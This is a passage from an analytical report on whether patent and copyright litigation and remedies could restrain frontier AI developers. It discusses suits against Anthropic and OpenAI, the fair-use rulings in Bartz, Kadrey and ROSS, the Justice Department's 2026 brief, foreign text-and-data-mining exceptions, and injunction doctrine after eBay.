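| Appeal (assumed) | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | 7 years 3 months | 4 years 2 months |
| New models in that time | 29 | 16 |

Even the faster route ends about 16 models too late, and a case could take much longer. TQ Delta sued DISH in July 2015, and the ruling on whether its two patents were eligible came more than eleven years later. That is extreme, but a developer with ample money and a good reason to delay could make a case last a long time. A judge can order the developer to stop using the method before trial, but is unlikely to while the patent's validity is in serious doubt.

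A product can be withdrawn before a patent case is decided. OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, four months after MITII sued for patent infringement. Even if the court rules for MITII, there is no longer an app to shut down, though MITII could still seek damages for the period when Sora was running.

Delay also weakens patents on training methods. A claim to a method covers performing the method, and a developer stops performing it when the training run ends. A later court order could prevent the next run, but it would not obviously prevent the developer from selling the finished model, unless the patent also claims the model. Delay is less of a problem when the patent holder seeks money, because US law allows damages for infringement up to six years before the suit.

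### Defensive portfolios

Some of the companies best placed to sue over AI methods are large technology companies that hold thousands of patents and rarely sue each other because they fear a countersuit. Calvin and Leung quote a Google patent lawyer who called this "mutually assured destruction". They also report that Google, Amazon and Facebook urged the Supreme Court in *Alice* to invalidate most kinds of software patents while continuing to collect them.

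Calvin and Leung report that Apple and Google each spent more on patent litigation than on research and development in 2011, when smartphone makers were suing one another. Google also bought Motorola that year for $12 billion, mainly for its patents, according to analysts. Keeping a patent costs much less than suing over one. At the 2020 fees Calvin and Leung list, a large company pays $12,600 over the life of a US patent, so an activist could easily afford to own a few.

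Google has owned a US patent on the original transformer since 2019, which is probably the closest thing to a patent on the foundation of modern AI. Its competitors built their language models on transformers anyway. Google did not try to stop them and has kept the patent for defensive use.

A portfolio would not have deterred the Tennessee foundation, which sells no AI model that Anthropic could accuse of infringement.

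The duty to publish remains a drawback for anyone who wants to keep a technique out of use, and some inventors publish a great deal. The Tennessee inventors attached a 6.6-megabyte file of circuit-design code and gave everyone permission under copyright to copy and modify it, provided they kept the notices attached. Anyone who used the code to build the patented device would still have needed a patent licence. An inventor who files only in the United States, and so gives up protection abroad, can ask the patent office not to publish the application before the grant. This keeps the method secret for a few years, but it becomes public when the patent is granted, which is also when the inventor can first enforce the patent.

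### The first suits against frontier developers

The Tennessee foundation sued Anthropic in federal court in Delaware on 20 July 2026. Brittain reports in *Anthropic sued for infringing neural network technology patents* that this is thought to be the first patent case against the company. It was the first to attract much attention, but GreyB's docket page *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI as parties to a patent case from October 2025.

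The foundation wants damages and an injunction against further infringement. The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*, drawing on Bloomberg Law's reading of the complaint, reports that the suit singles out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The features at issue include a system for scheduling work in the background and an "engine" that consolidates memory. Claude Code runs partly on customers' computers, so the suit fits the pattern of suing over what outsiders can examine.

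Both patents seem a poor match for these features. The second, the University of Tennessee Research Foundation's *Method and apparatus for constructing a dynamic adaptive neural network array (DANNA)*, includes claims to a circuit element that can act as either a neuron or a synapse. The element gathers charge, compares it with a threshold and fires, provided enough time has passed since it last fired. Claude, by contrast, is a large language model running on general-purpose AI chips, and ordinary software can schedule background work.

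The patent's account of the field makes the match look worse. It describes back-propagation, which adjusts a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors, as a method that typically does not scale well, and presents evolutionary methods as more promising. Developers later used back-propagation to train frontier models at enormous scale. The foundation may persuade the judge to read the claims more broadly, but doing so will be difficult.

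Anthropic rejected the allegations, The Sociable reported. By 14 October, Anthropic had argued that it should not have to face the suit because the patents do not cover Claude (Lidgett, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks To Dodge AI Patent Suit From U. of Tenn*). That is the latest step on public record as of early December 2026. If the case continues, the judge will probably have to decide what the patent claims mean before anyone can decide whether Claude infringes them.

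Even a complete victory for the foundation would do little to restrain frontier development. Anthropic could change how Claude Code schedules tasks and stores memories while its training runs continued. The foundation also earns money by licensing inventions, and part of its complaint is that Anthropic never took a licence. An injunction would be most useful to it for negotiating a higher licence fee.

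The second pair of suits came on 12 November 2026, when Flinn Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies, a Texas company, sued Anthropic and OpenAI separately in Delaware. The company holds patents on the work of Flinn and Moneypenny and says that the two developers infringe five of them. Weld (2026), in *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*, describes the patents as covering attention, the technique by which a model weighs some parts of its input more heavily than others, as used in training. Reuters' *Anthropic et OpenAI poursuivis en justice pour violation présumée des brevets d'inventeurs* reports a much wider accusation, that the developers built their businesses on reasoning, search, memory, coding, agentic and multimodal capabilities that the patents contain. ("Multimodal" means able to handle images or sound as well as text.)

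Flinn's company is seeking unspecified damages. Its suits were only three weeks old in early December, and neither developer had commented when Reuters reported them. They could be far more serious than the Tennessee case, because Claude and ChatGPT would be of little use without attention or the ability to reason. But the request for damages suggests that the company would settle for money.

### A patent that could bite

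Despite these cases, a patent could still cause trouble for a frontier developer. Suppose that an owner has a pending application from 2016 with a long, detailed description. In 2026 it writes a claim that covers how every leading model reasons through a problem before answering, and infringement would be visible in the product. The claim describes a technical improvement, so it survives *Alice*, and no earlier publication discloses it. The owner makes no products, so it need not fear a countersuit. Such a patent would avoid most of the obstacles to coverage and detection, and the owner could have it within a year.

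The Flinn suits are the nearest real example, and they show why such a patent is hard to obtain. A claim broad enough to cover every leading model is also likely to cover earlier work. Flinn's company says that the inventors filed their patents in 2015 and 2016, before Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. But other researchers had published neural networks with attention in 2014. The claims must therefore include something those networks lacked, and the company must show that Claude and ChatGPT include it too. If the company succeeds, which is possible, the developers may have to pay a great deal, since damages can reflect how much an invention contributes to a product.

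Whether such a patent could make a developer give up a model depends mostly on how important the patented feature is. A developer can remove animated characters from an app with little loss, but a frontier model needs reasoning. If the owner of a patent on a reasoning method refused every offer, the developer would have to find another method or hope that the court ordered payment instead of issuing an injunction.

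A patent holder can also reach the whole industry through one defendant by suing a chipmaker. Neural AI, another Texas company, sued Nvidia in 2024 over three patents on running neural networks on graphics processors, which came from the start-up Neurala. Mondaq's *NVIDIA AI Chips Targeted In New West Texas Complaint* lists seven generations of Nvidia's chip designs among the targets. Nvidia sells these products openly, so Neural AI can buy and study them, and an order against selling them would affect many developers at once. However, the patents go back to a provisional filing of September 2006. They should expire in about 2027, apart from any extension for slow examination, so an injunction would have little time left to run.

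## Copyright in training data and the US government's support for developers

Copyright avoids several of the difficulties with patents. Authors get it without having to apply, and it covers the copying that training involves. To train a model on text, a developer downloads the works, cleans and stores them, and runs them through the model, making complete copies along the way. A developer that does this without the owners' permission therefore needs a legal defence.

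A patent owner can rarely tell from outside how a developer trained a model, but if a model repeats a newspaper article almost word for word, the newspaper has evidence of copying and good grounds to sue. Its lawyers can then demand the datasets and the messages that staff wrote about them. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that the *New York Times*'s lawyers, in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, obtained a message in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" for what publishers offer.

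A developer can easily leave any single author's books out of its training data, but lawsuits now combine large numbers of works. Publishers in the OpenAI litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). US law lets an owner who registered a work in time claim at least $750 for it without proving loss. If every claim succeeded and the judge counted every work separately, the minimum damages would be $8.1 billion.

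The developers' main defence is fair use, which they have to prove. US judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A commercial purpose counts against the user. A "transformative" use, one that does something different with the work instead of replacing it, counts in the user's favour.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than collections of facts.
3. How much the user copied, compared with what the purpose required.
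4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

### Three rulings on fair use

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, was the first major ruling on a frontier developer. Authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in northern California found the training "exceedingly transformative", comparing it to a person reading books, remembering their themes and style, and writing something new. But Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books to build a permanent central library, and kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup treated this as a separate use that displaced sales and was not fair. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) notes that Alsup left open whether pirating a book purely for training could be fair. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

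Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. This gave developers a lawful source of training data that is cheap by their standards. Anthropic's pirated library held more than seven million copies. Buying seven million books at an assumed $15 each would have cost $105 million, or about 0.02% of the company's $517 billion in compute agreements.

Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about Meta's Llama models. Meta won, but Chhabria suggested that training on copyrighted works without permission would usually be unlawful because of what he called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones, which may draw readers away from human novelists even if none of them copies a sentence. The authors who sued Meta lost because they had barely argued this and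 had little evidence for it. The theory therefore did not decide the case and does not bind other judges, but later plaintiffs can hire economists to measure the effect.

The third case, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, went against the company that did the training. ROSS was building a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, and ROSS had about ten million of them. The program still had to learn which passages answered which questions, according to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the opinion of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

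The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, short summaries of points of law that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its research service, Westlaw. The trial judge compared the headnotes, questions and court opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes. ROSS advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. ROSS argued that it never showed headnotes to its users and copied them only as an intermediate step. The court replied that such copying is justified when it is the only way to reach the unprotected parts of a work, but that ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions. It wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," as quoted in the National Law Review.

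This is how the factors came out in the three cases:

| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer | Developer | Owner |
| Nature of the work | Owner | Owner | Developer |
| Amount copied | Developer | Developer | Owner |
| Market effect | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence | Owner |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

The rulings conflict most directly over whether to count the licence fees that authors could have charged for training. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them. Chhabria reasoned that doing so would be circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the training was not fair use, which is the question the judge is trying to answer. The Third Circuit did count them, finding a fast-growing market for headnotes as training data, although Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to outsiders for that purpose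 and was only using them to train its own AI search products.

Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the decisions can be reconciled if the first factor works as a threshold, so that licensing evidence matters only when the training is not transformative. The Third Circuit decided that ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best" before it considered the market.

In a footnote, the court distinguished ROSS's program, which could only return passages that judges had already written, from the generative models in *Bartz* and the OpenAI litigation, which produce new text. The court did not hold that training generative models is fair use, but the distinction gives their developers a good argument on the first factor. No federal appeals court has yet decided whether such training is fair use.

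The ROSS case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a frontier developer, because ROSS copied from one competitor to build a substitute for that competitor's product and had free material available. The news publishers' cases may resemble ROSS more than the novelists' cases do, because people ask chatbots for the news and may then not visit the newspaper's site.

### Why ROSS closed

ROSS Intelligence had been out of business for more than five years when it lost on appeal. Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020. In December ROSS announced that it would close, saying the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise another round of funding. LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020) reported that the company would let its staff go but keep fighting in court.

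That is the company's own account, and it had an obvious reason to blame its opponent. The analyst Hugh Logue (2020), in *ROSS Intelligence Blames Thomson Reuters Lawsuit for Shutdown*, thought ROSS's high valuation and rapid spending had not helped either. The two explanations are compatible, because a start-up that spends quickly depends on its next round of funding, and a high earlier valuation makes that round harder to raise even without a lawsuit. The suit probably made a difficult round impossible, though nobody can say whether ROSS would have survived without it.

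No court had ordered ROSS to stop. The first ruling that it had infringed came in February 2025, four years after it closed, so the harm came from the cost and uncertainty of the lawsuit, which ROSS would have faced even if it had been in the right. This is the clearest example of copyright helping to end an AI company, but it did not end the technology. ROSS arranged for its customers to move to three competitors, including Casetext, which Thomson Reuters itself bought in 2023 to acquire Casetext's AI legal assistant.

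Frontier developers also depend on investors, and for much larger amounts, so in principle the same thing could happen to them. So far, however, investors have continued to fund the leading developers despite the many lawsuits.

### The case against OpenAI

The most important pending case is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a dozen suits against OpenAI that the courts combined in April 2025, including those by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by 5 December.

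The *Times* argues that the California decisions should not help OpenAI. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) gives two reasons. The authors who sued in those cases did not show that the models' output competed with their books, and a New York judge has to put rulings by the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, ahead of those by any trial judge in California.

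The newspaper has better evidence of competition than the authors had. Digiday reports that Microsoft compared how often people clicked through to news sites from its search engine, Bing, and its chatbot, Copilot. The rate for the sites of the *Times* and the *Daily News* was 83% to 93% lower from Copilot.

But this evidence is mainly about what a chatbot does with the news, not about training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, drew that distinction in a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Stein agreed, OpenAI would have to change how ChatGPT uses web pages or pay for them, but it could train its next model as before.

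Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid the fair use question. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet accuse OpenAI of stripping titles, authors' names and copyright notices from articles before training on them. A separate rule of US copyright law forbids this in some circumstances. An appeals court revived their suit on 4 December 2026, according to TheWrap's *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. The sites want at least $2,500 per violation and the removal of all copyrighted material from OpenAI's training sets. If they won only on this rule, OpenAI could comply in future by leaving this information in.

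### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation. Such a statement gives a court the federal government's views on a case between other parties. The government can file one without the judge's permission, and the judge does not have to follow it. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the filing as apparently the government's first direct intervention in the suits over AI training. NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path* notes that it was also a change of side for the department, which had for years tended to favour copyright owners.

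The Justice Department's legal argument starts by separating training from output. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026), the department regards training as "exceedingly transformative" because it turns text into numbers and extracts statistical relationships between words instead of offering the text to readers. Training doesn't show articles to anyone, so it cannot replace them. If a model later reproduces an article, the newspaper that published it can sue over that output. The department's statement left open whether OpenAI acquired and stored its training data lawfully.

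The department also argued against the market dilution theory, saying that copyright protects an author's expression, not the author's share of a genre. Its example was Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department argued that, under Chhabria's reasoning, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever her later books competed with his. The comparison leaves out quantity. One writer who learned from Hemingway could not noticeably shrink the market for his books, but Chhabria was worried about a machine that can produce more books than all living authors.

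According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, the Justice Department argued that legal rules which seriously hinder the American AI industry threaten national security and help foreign adversaries. The department listed military uses of AI: analysing intelligence, improving drones and other weapons, and recommending actions on the battlefield. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who signed the statement, said in a post quoted in Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) that the administration would never let a "plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law" put the country at a disadvantage.

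However, the department did not say that copyright could destroy the industry. A 2025 Lawfare article had called copyright lawsuits an "existential threat" to the leading American labs. The Insider reports that the department expressly declined to say this about paid licensing, and claimed only that it would at least slow innovation and put American companies behind competitors in countries that do not always respect US rights. Albanese (2026) notes in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department, in a footnote, took no position on whether licensing was feasible.

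The government concedes that compulsory payment for copyrighted training data would slow American developers without stopping them. Some advocates of restraint want roughly that effect, but the government considers it reason enough to intervene.

The department also warned that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, which would leave them with an oligopoly. That worry is reasonable for start-ups, but it fits this case poorly because the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, are among the companies best able to pay.

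The *Times* replied that the administration "is siding with a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work, it said, those companies stole. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, its spokesperson added that AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly for what they used. So even the industry's most prominent opponent in court is publicly asking for payment rather than an end to training.

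### A divided government

In May 2025, the US Copyright Office had taken a more cautious view in an advance version of a report on AI training. It treated fair use as a question of degree. The office thought non-commercial research that does not let users reproduce the works might well be fair, but that copying pirated works to generate competing material probably would not be when licences were reasonably available. It also endorsed the theory of market dilution.

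Soon afterwards the Trump administration tried to remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. She sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let the administration remove her while the case continues. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the office may therefore still publish a final version. The Justice Department told Stein that Perlmutter's view deserved no deference.

The law professor Matthew Sag, who has argued for more than a decade that copying for computer analysis is usually fair, broadly supports the department. He thinks a court would be unlikely to cite national security as a reason for its reading of the Copyright Act, but might take it into account "below the surface". If he is right, the statement could affect the outcome in a way that would be hard to detect or correct on appeal.

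Sag's main reservation is that the department separates training from output too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. It would be artificial to call the training fair while ignoring the model's evident purpose. He would analyse the two uses separately but let a court consider a developer's conduct with outputs when it judges the training. Frontier developers could probably work under that rule, since they train on large and varied collections and are not trying to build models that copy existing works.

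### Licensing billions of works

Sag also thinks the department missed the best argument against compulsory licensing, which is that it does not scale to the billions of works needed to train a frontier model. Licensing can handle millions of works. ASCAP, for instance, licenses music on behalf of a very large number of songwriters, so a radio station does not have to find each one. But most of the works needed for training are by people who belong to no such organization. The licensing deals reported in the news cover a tiny part of what developers need.

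Suppose a hypothetical developer wants to train on five billion works and can sign a thousand licences a day. Licensing them all would take about 13,700 years if each licence covered one work, and still almost 14 years if each covered a thousand.

The Copyright Alliance (2026) told Stein the opposite, that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. David Buttle, who founded Spur, a coalition that helps publishers license their work to AI companies, similarly told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers. Each side is probably right about a different kind of material. A developer can buy access to a newspaper archive because it has one owner with a legal department, but no one negotiates for the people who wrote the comments, blog posts and forum threads that make up much of the web.

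If Sag is right, copyright could restrain AI development more than it first appears to. If training required permission and developers could not obtain it for most of the web, copyright would raise costs and also deprive all developers at once of much of their training material. No patent discussed so far could do that. Developers could fall back on books they had bought, archives they had licensed and text that their own models had written, but the loss might be severe.

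That prospect would also make a government much more likely to step in. It could let a collective body license works even for owners who have not joined it, as the Nordic countries already do for some works. The Copyright Office has suggested that policymakers could consider collective approaches if gaps in the market persist. Licensing works this way would solve the problem of scale and get authors paid. But it would treat authors who did nothing as having given permission, which would remove most of copyright's power to stop anyone from using their works.

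### Exceptions for text and data mining

Some countries settled the matter by statute before most people had heard of generative AI. Their laws permit text and data mining, which means copying works so that a computer can analyse them.

Japan has had one of the broadest copyright exceptions since 2019. Anyone may use a work, even commercially, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Training a model to learn the patterns of language usually qualifies, but copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis might not. Singapore followed in 2021 with an exception for computational data analysis. The user must have lawful access to the work, so the exception doesn't cover bypassing a paywall, but owners can't override it by contract.

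Copyright owners have more power in the European Union. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, which owners of online works do with a machine-readable notice. Research organisations may mine works they can lawfully access even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to have a copyright policy when they put a model on the European market, wherever they trained it, as Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* points out.

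Under an opt-out, a developer does not have to find billions of owners, because it can use any work whose owner has not objected. The owners most likely to opt out are publishers with valuable archives, and many of them do so in order to sell a licence.

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that the European exception has limits. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that the memorised text inside them was itself a copy. The exception covers copies made to analyse a work, but the court held that it did not cover a model that keeps the work. It ordered OpenAI to stop and held it liable for damages. This was a first-instance ruling and was open to appeal.

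The German court's reasoning could be more dangerous to developers than the result, because if a model contains copies of protected works, an order against copying might apply to the model and not just to its answers. Courts disagree about whether models contain such copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's weights did not contain copies of the pictures used to train it. The practical stakes in the German case were small because OpenAI could block the nine songs or pay for them, and GEMA, which collects royalties, had already proposed a licence for AI developers.

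India has no special exception for AI training. Even so, in July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI an order against OpenAI before trial, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). The case continues.

### How far governments have overridden copyright

Japan and Singapore have come closest to overriding copyright in training data. Their legislatures narrowed the right in advance, so a copyright owner there usually has no legal claim to stop a developer from training on their work. The European Union narrowed the right less, and owners there can still opt out of having their work used for training.

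The United States has not overridden copyright so far. The executive branch has taken the position, including in a national policy framework of March 2026, that training on copyrighted material does not in itself break the law. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged other G20 countries to allow it too. But the Justice Department only asked Judge Stein to read the existing statute in OpenAI's favour, and it acknowledged that rewriting copyright for a new technology is a job for the legislature.

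It also has a stronger power that it did not use. When a company copies a work for the US government and with its authorisation, the owner can claim compensation from the government but cannot sue the company. Revera reports that the department expressly did not claim this protection for OpenAI. The *Times* can therefore still pursue its full claim, and Stein could still rule against both OpenAI and the government.

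Japan and Singapore limited copyright through ordinary legislation, so the condition that the government leaves the right alone has failed there. In the United States, that condition is under pressure from arguments in court. Both methods are lawful. If OpenAI lost, it could appeal, and the administration could ask Congress for an exception like Japan's. The exception might be unnecessary if the court let OpenAI keep training in return for payment, which the *Times* says it wants.

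## When courts order payment instead of a stop

A US court that finds infringement must then choose a remedy. If it issues an injunction, the developer must stop the infringing work or buy the owner's permission to continue, and an owner who wants the work to end can refuse to sell at any price. If the court awards only money, the developer can continue over the owner's objection as long as it pays.

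### The *eBay* test

Until 2006, courts almost automatically granted an injunction when they found patent infringement. *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases* (Acri, 2024) cites earlier findings that they did so in 94% to 100% of such cases.

That changed with the US Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on an electronic marketplace and sued eBay after the two failed to agree on a licence. A jury found infringement. The trial judge refused an injunction, largely because MercExchange was willing to license the patent and did not use it. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that an injunction should follow except in unusual cases. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches and held that a patent owner must show four things:

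1. It has suffered an irreparable injury, meaning one that a later payment cannot put right.
2. Damages and similar remedies are inadequate to compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the owner and the infringer justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Court treated the right to exclude others and the remedy for violating it as separate matters. The Patent Act and the Copyright Act both say only that judges "may" grant injunctions. Sag and Samuelson found in *Discovering eBay's Impact* that courts have granted fewer injunctions in copyright cases too since the decision. The trial judge again refused to grant MercExchange an injunction, and in 2008 eBay bought the patents.

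Owners that sell no product seldom pass the test for an injunction. A manufacturer loses customers to the infringer, whose exact value is hard to calculate, but a licensing company loses a fee, which a court can estimate. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices in *eBay*, added that such companies can use the threat of an injunction to charge far more than a minor component is worth.

*Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (Seaman, 2016) covers seven and a half years of contested injunction decisions. Companies whose business is asserting patents won an injunction in 16% of their cases, and all other patent owners in about 80% of theirs. Even the 16% probably overstates these companies' chances, because many no longer ask for an injunction. Acri estimates that requests from owners without products fell by 87% relative to the period before *eBay*, and grants by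 91%.

The Supreme Court said that university researchers and independent inventors might pass the test for an injunction even if they prefer to license their patents. That helps the University of Tennessee's foundation in its suit against Anthropic.

The founders in the invented example want to stop a developer they think is dangerous. They refuse all offers, so it is hard to argue that a fee would compensate them. But they fear injury to the world, and the test requires injury to the owner. Their argument fits better under the public interest, though the developer would respond by citing the benefits of its models, and the Justice Department might well support the developer.

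### When the invention is essential

Collision Communications, a company with no competing product, won $445 million from Samsung in October 2025 over smartphone patents, then asked for an injunction on one of them. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the USPTO filed a statement arguing that an owner without a product can suffer irreparable harm, partly because patents are hard to value. The department leaned towards the patent owner in that filing, but in September 2026 it backed OpenAI against copyright owners.

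Judge Rodney Gilstrap refused the injunction in *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2026) in May 2026. He accepted that Collision had shown irreparable harm and that money was inadequate, which most such owners fail to show. Collision lost on the other two factors because it had offered little evidence about hardship and none about the public interest. According to RPX's *Spotlight Drawn to the “Ongoing-Violations Doctrine”* (2026), Samsung had warned that an injunction would remove more than a quarter of the US smartphone market.

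In a commentary on the decision, Rich (2026) points to a footnote about Collision's arguments. At trial, Collision argued that its technology was central to Samsung's phones and that Samsung had no alternative, which helped increase the damages. When it later sought an injunction, it argued that Samsung could stop infringing within a month.

Anyone who wanted to stop a frontier developer would face the same problem. Only a patent on something hard to replace could stop one, but an injunction would cause more hardship and affect more customers the harder that thing is to replace. Rich thinks that patent owners without products will now find it nearly impossible to get an injunction without the government's support. That may be slightly too strong, since Gilstrap's decision rested on a lack of evidence, and an owner who supplied it might do better.

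### Royalties for continued use

If a judge refuses an injunction and the infringer carries on, the patent owner still has to be paid for future use. In *Paice v. Toyota Motor* (2007), the Federal Circuit approved letting the two sides try to negotiate a licence first. If they fail, the judge sets an ongoing royalty, which the infringer pays until the patent expires. The trial judge in that case had refused to stop Toyota from selling hybrid cars and set a royalty of $25 per vehicle, the same rate the jury had used for past sales.

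*Ongoing Royalties for Patent Infringement* found that judges usually set higher royalty rates than juries did, though they follow no consistent method. One reason for the higher rates is that the infringer now knows it is using a valid patent. The law firm Finnegan describes a case in which the judge set the royalty at two and a half times the jury's rate.

In the invented example, the patented method saves the developer up to $430 million a training run. Suppose a jury values past use at $100 million a run and the judge multiplies that by 2.5. The developer pays $250 million a run and is still up to $180 million better off than with the old method. It keeps training, and the founders receive a large income from work they wanted to prevent.

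### Import bans

A patent owner can avoid the *eBay* test by going to the US International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that handles complaints about unfair imports. The ITC cannot award damages. Its main remedy is an exclusion order, under which customs officers keep infringing goods out of the country. A case usually takes about a year and a half. An owner without a product can qualify if it has invested enough in research or licensing in the United States.

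The obvious target for an ITC exclusion order is AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. An order against the leading designs would affect nearly every American developer, though it would not remove chips already installed in data centres. The ITC could not block a model that arrived over the internet, because the Federal Circuit held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the agency's power covers physical articles and not digital transmissions.

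The government can also block an exclusion order. The ITC has to consider public welfare and competition before issuing one, and in 1980 it declined to exclude parts for particle accelerators because physicists needed them for research. The president then has 60 days to disapprove an order on policy grounds. The Obama administration did so in 2013, blocking a ban that Samsung had won on older iPhones and iPads. A president who regards AI as a matter of national security would be very unlikely to let a ban on the necessary chips take effect.

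Bans on consumer products sometimes take effect, and companies adapt. After the ITC banned some Apple Watches in 2023 over patents owned by the medical device maker Masimo, Apple disabled the blood-oxygen feature on new watches in the United States and kept selling them.

### Destroying a model

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act provides a harsher remedy, letting a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. A copyright owner could argue that a model contains copies of its training data, as the Munich court held in the song lyrics case, or that the model is a device for making them. The *New York Times*'s 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft sought the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates the newspaper's articles, although its spokesperson now talks about fair payment.

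As of early December 2026, no publicly reported ruling orders a developer to destroy a trained frontier model. Under the statute, a court again "may" order destruction but doesn't have to, so a judge who found infringement could choose a milder remedy, such as deleting a dataset or making the developer block certain outputs.

Destroying a model is feasible, though. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. That was a privacy settlement with a regulator, and Everalbum's models were worth very little compared with Claude or ChatGPT.

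### The developer's choice

A developer that cares only about money will proceed without permission when

G > p × (D + q × S)

G is what the developer gains by proceeding, compared with its best lawful alternative. The chance that it is caught and loses in court is p, and D is the damages it would then pay. The chance that the court also issues an injunction is q, and S is the cost of stopping. If the developer is working for the US government, q can be zero because the rights owner can only claim compensation.

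The table works through two hypothetical cases. In one, a frontier developer faces an owner with no product, and in the other, a small firm faces an owner that competes with it. The values of q are based on Seaman's grant rates, and all the other numbers are assumptions.

| | Frontier developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| G, gain from proceeding (assumed) | $20 billion | $5 million |
| p, chance of losing (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
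| D, damages (assumed) | $2 billion | $2 million |
| q, chance of an injunction (assumed) | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| S, cost of stopping (assumed) | $30 billion | $20 million |
| Expected cost, p × (D + q × S) | $3.4 billion | $9 million |
| Decision | Proceed | Do not proceed |

The risk of an injunction restrains the small firm. Damages alone have an expected cost of only $1 million, and if q, the chance of an injunction after a loss, fell to 0.16, the total would be $2.6 million and the firm would go ahead. The frontier developer would proceed even if q rose to 0.8, which would make its expected cost $13 billion. If an injunction were certain after a loss, the expected cost would be $16 billion, still less than the gain. The developer would hold back only if an injunction were certain after a loss and its chance of losing also rose above about 63%.

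These results depend heavily on S. The table assumes that stopping would cost the small firm four times its gain, because it would lose its only business, but would cost the frontier developer one and a half times its gain. If the ratio were four for both and q were 0.8, the frontier developer's expected cost would be $33 billion and it would hold back too. A developer is therefore most vulnerable if all its products depend on one infringing method. An injunction against a single model would hurt less, because developers now replace their models every few months.

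The formula also leaves out the cost of the lawsuit. Legal costs helped to close ROSS before any court had ruled against it, but a frontier developer can afford them.

### The *Bartz* settlement

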